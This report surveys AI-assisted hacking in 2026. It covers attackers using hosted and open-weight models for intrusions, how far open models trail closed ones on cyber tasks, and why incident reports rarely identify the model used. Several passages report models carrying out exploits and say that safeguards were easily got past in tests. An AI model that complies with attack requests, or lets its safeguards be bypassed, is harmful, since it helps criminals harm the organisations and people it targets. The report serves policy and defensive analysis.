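*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui on an attack against a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attackers chose the target and asked the model to find a way in, without saying how to study the network or which services to try. Ninety minutes later, the model had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw. Loui said the attackers simply trusted the model's training data and its harness, the software that guides a model's actions and manages its memory.

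The case can't show how much each of the two contributed. Iozzo tested this more directly in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*. Open models trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus at finding bugs in harder programs, and a good harness closed most of the gap. But GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout, unlike the other open models, including GLM-5, which has the same base model. Iozzo concludes that post-training matters more than architecture. Outsiders don't know what Z.ai changed between the two versions, so the improvement could have come from training on security tasks or from general practice as an agent.

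### Misuse of hosted models

The most detailed accounts of attacks come from developers, who can read what customers send to their hosted models. ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, describes a Chinese-backed group that used Claude to run intrusions. AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work in each operation, and people stepped in at four to six decision points.

Anthropic has also found evidence that AI lets low-skilled attackers work at the level of much more capable ones, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. If so, the skill these attackers gained came from training that Anthropic did for its ordinary customers. General coding and agent training can make a model fairly effective against weakly defended networks, as the results for Opus 5 suggest, so the finding isn't evidence that the model had practised attacks.

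Illegal resale makes this kind of misuse harder for a developer to stop, because the account holder is no longer the person typing the requests. That undermines identity checks like those OpenAI uses for its less restricted models.

### Open models as released

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computers avoids the developer's monitoring, and may not need to retrain the model to make it cooperate. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but that the testers easily got around the refusals.

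Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, can build complete exploits on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models, so it has an interest in this result. But SaferAI and AISI, which don't sell models, saw much the same weakness in earlier open models.

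An attacker who chooses an open model therefore mainly gives up skill. AISI measured the loss by finding the older closed model that each open model matched. It used 70 short tasks and a smaller set of simulated networks, including one where the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) made a similar comparison in October with Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI describes a further test it ran on three new networks with stronger security.

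| Test | Open model | Closed model or level it matched | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT‑5.3‑Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, 32-step attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, benchmark index | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
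| AISI, three new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4 months to release, 5 to open weights |

Open models released between January and September 2025 trailed the best closed models by 6 to 10 months. The gap had narrowed by July 2026, and AISI says it has broadly held since. A steady gap means that the models anyone can download are improving about as fast as the best closed ones, which is little comfort to defenders. By November, anyone could download a model that did about as well on AISI's new networks as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners five months earlier.

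Open models seem to lag behind closed ones more in security than in general. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the overall gap at four months, measured in May, but gives a gap of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Gaps vary by task for many reasons, so a larger gap in security doesn't necessarily mean that closed developers have done more security training.

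A low price makes up for some of a weaker model's lack of skill. At list prices, one long attempt at an AISI network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $1,000, an attacker could make about 840 attempts with the DeepSeek model or 11 with either Opus model. The DeepSeek model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 32-step attack, so it would often fail, but an attacker scanning thousands of organisations for an old flaw can tolerate many failures. This fits the NCSC's description of attacks that are cheap and persistent but not new.

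These figures probably underestimate the open models slightly, because AISI made no special effort to get the most out of them. However, the networks in its July tests had no active defenders. When a model stalled partway through an attack, the testers couldn't tell whether it lacked security skill or had lost track of a long plan.

### How much harm open models have done

People disagree about what the narrow gap has meant in practice. Earlier in the autumn, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, and that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. Lambert concluded that releasing the weights of Mythos Preview in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster.

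A run of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". At the end of the month, Lambert still largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it", and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for the disruption ahead.

Both sides can cite an experiment that Epoch AI published on 29 October. Its researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, and did so for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. This shows that an open model can do serious exploit work as released. But as Lambert points out, a working exploit is one of several steps, since the attacker still has to bring victims to a malicious website. Benchmarks of exploit development don't measure the other steps.

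### Models retrained for crime

Much less is known about models that criminals have retrained. In a 2025 assessment of the years to 2027, the NCSC expected only highly capable states to have the money, training data and expertise to make full use of AI in advanced operations. It judged that most other groups would almost certainly use or repurpose existing commercial and open models.

The results for open models make that forecast more plausible. If a downloaded model refuses almost nothing, a criminal gains little by training its refusals away. Adding skill is harder, and even OpenAI's well-equipped team did not greatly improve gpt-oss's cyber skill by retraining it for attack. A group that spent months on such a project might also find that the next free model was better. OpenAI's later success with GPT‑5.6‑Cyber shows that attack training can work on a stronger model, so a state with enough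 resources might find it worthwhile, and would have no reason to announce it.

A seller's claim that a criminal product runs on a specially trained model is weak evidence that it does. The seller could be passing requests to an existing model under a new name, and a buyer who got willing, competent answers would have no easy way to tell. Checking would require access to the product's parameters or a careful comparison of its answers with those of known models. It is unclear how many of these products are renamed existing models, but any that are count as misuse of hosted or open models.

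### The Five Eyes warning and what followed

In June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, issued a joint warning. Fadilpašić (2026), *'Act now'*, described it in the headline as a warning that models "specialized for cyber attacks" were only months away.

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) makes the broader forecast that frontier AI models will transform both attack and defence in months, "not years". A general model that becomes good at attacks as it improves at everything else would fulfil that forecast without specialised training. Specialised models already existed by then, and OpenAI had released one, GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, to vetted users in April.

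In the first months after the warning, vendors issued patches at record rates, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents and noted that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still hadn't seen a matching rise in exploitation.

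Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the marked rise since September. The two statements are compatible, because AI-assisted attacks could have grown quickly from a low starting point while exploitation as a whole grew far more slowly than the discovery of flaws. Investigators also receive incident reports late. On 1 December, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) described a report that some security companies were struggling to keep up with a rise in attacks attributed to AI, though not everyone agreed.

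The forecast about capability looks sounder. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models solved the hardest simulated network AISI had built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". But the test doesn't show that attackers have used either model this way.

### Why field reports say little about training

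Investigators usually work from what an attack leaves on the victim's systems, such as logs and malicious files. These can suggest that an agent carried out the attack, if it moved quickly or tried many things, but they seldom identify the model the agent used. An attacker can also switch models without changing the rest of the software. Analysts told Johnson that attackers increasingly build new malware for each victim, which makes it harder even to link attacks to a known group.

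Developers can identify the model an attacker used only when it is their own. Mishcon de Reya notes that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers do.

Known cases can give a misleading picture of which models attackers use. Suppose 50 groups use hosted models and 150 run open ones. If developers catch 20 of the groups using hosted models, and investigators identify the model for only 3 of the groups running open ones, hosted models account for 87% of known cases but only 25% of groups.

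Detected attackers also differ from the rest in skill. The agents in the NCSC's account were easy to spot because they were noisy, and the agency warned that future versions might not be. A careful group using a retrained model could be missing from every public report, so the lack of confirmed cases is only modest evidence that such models are rare.

If investigators recovered an attacker's files, they might learn which model the attacker used and what the attacker asked it to do, but not which part of the model's training made the attack possible.
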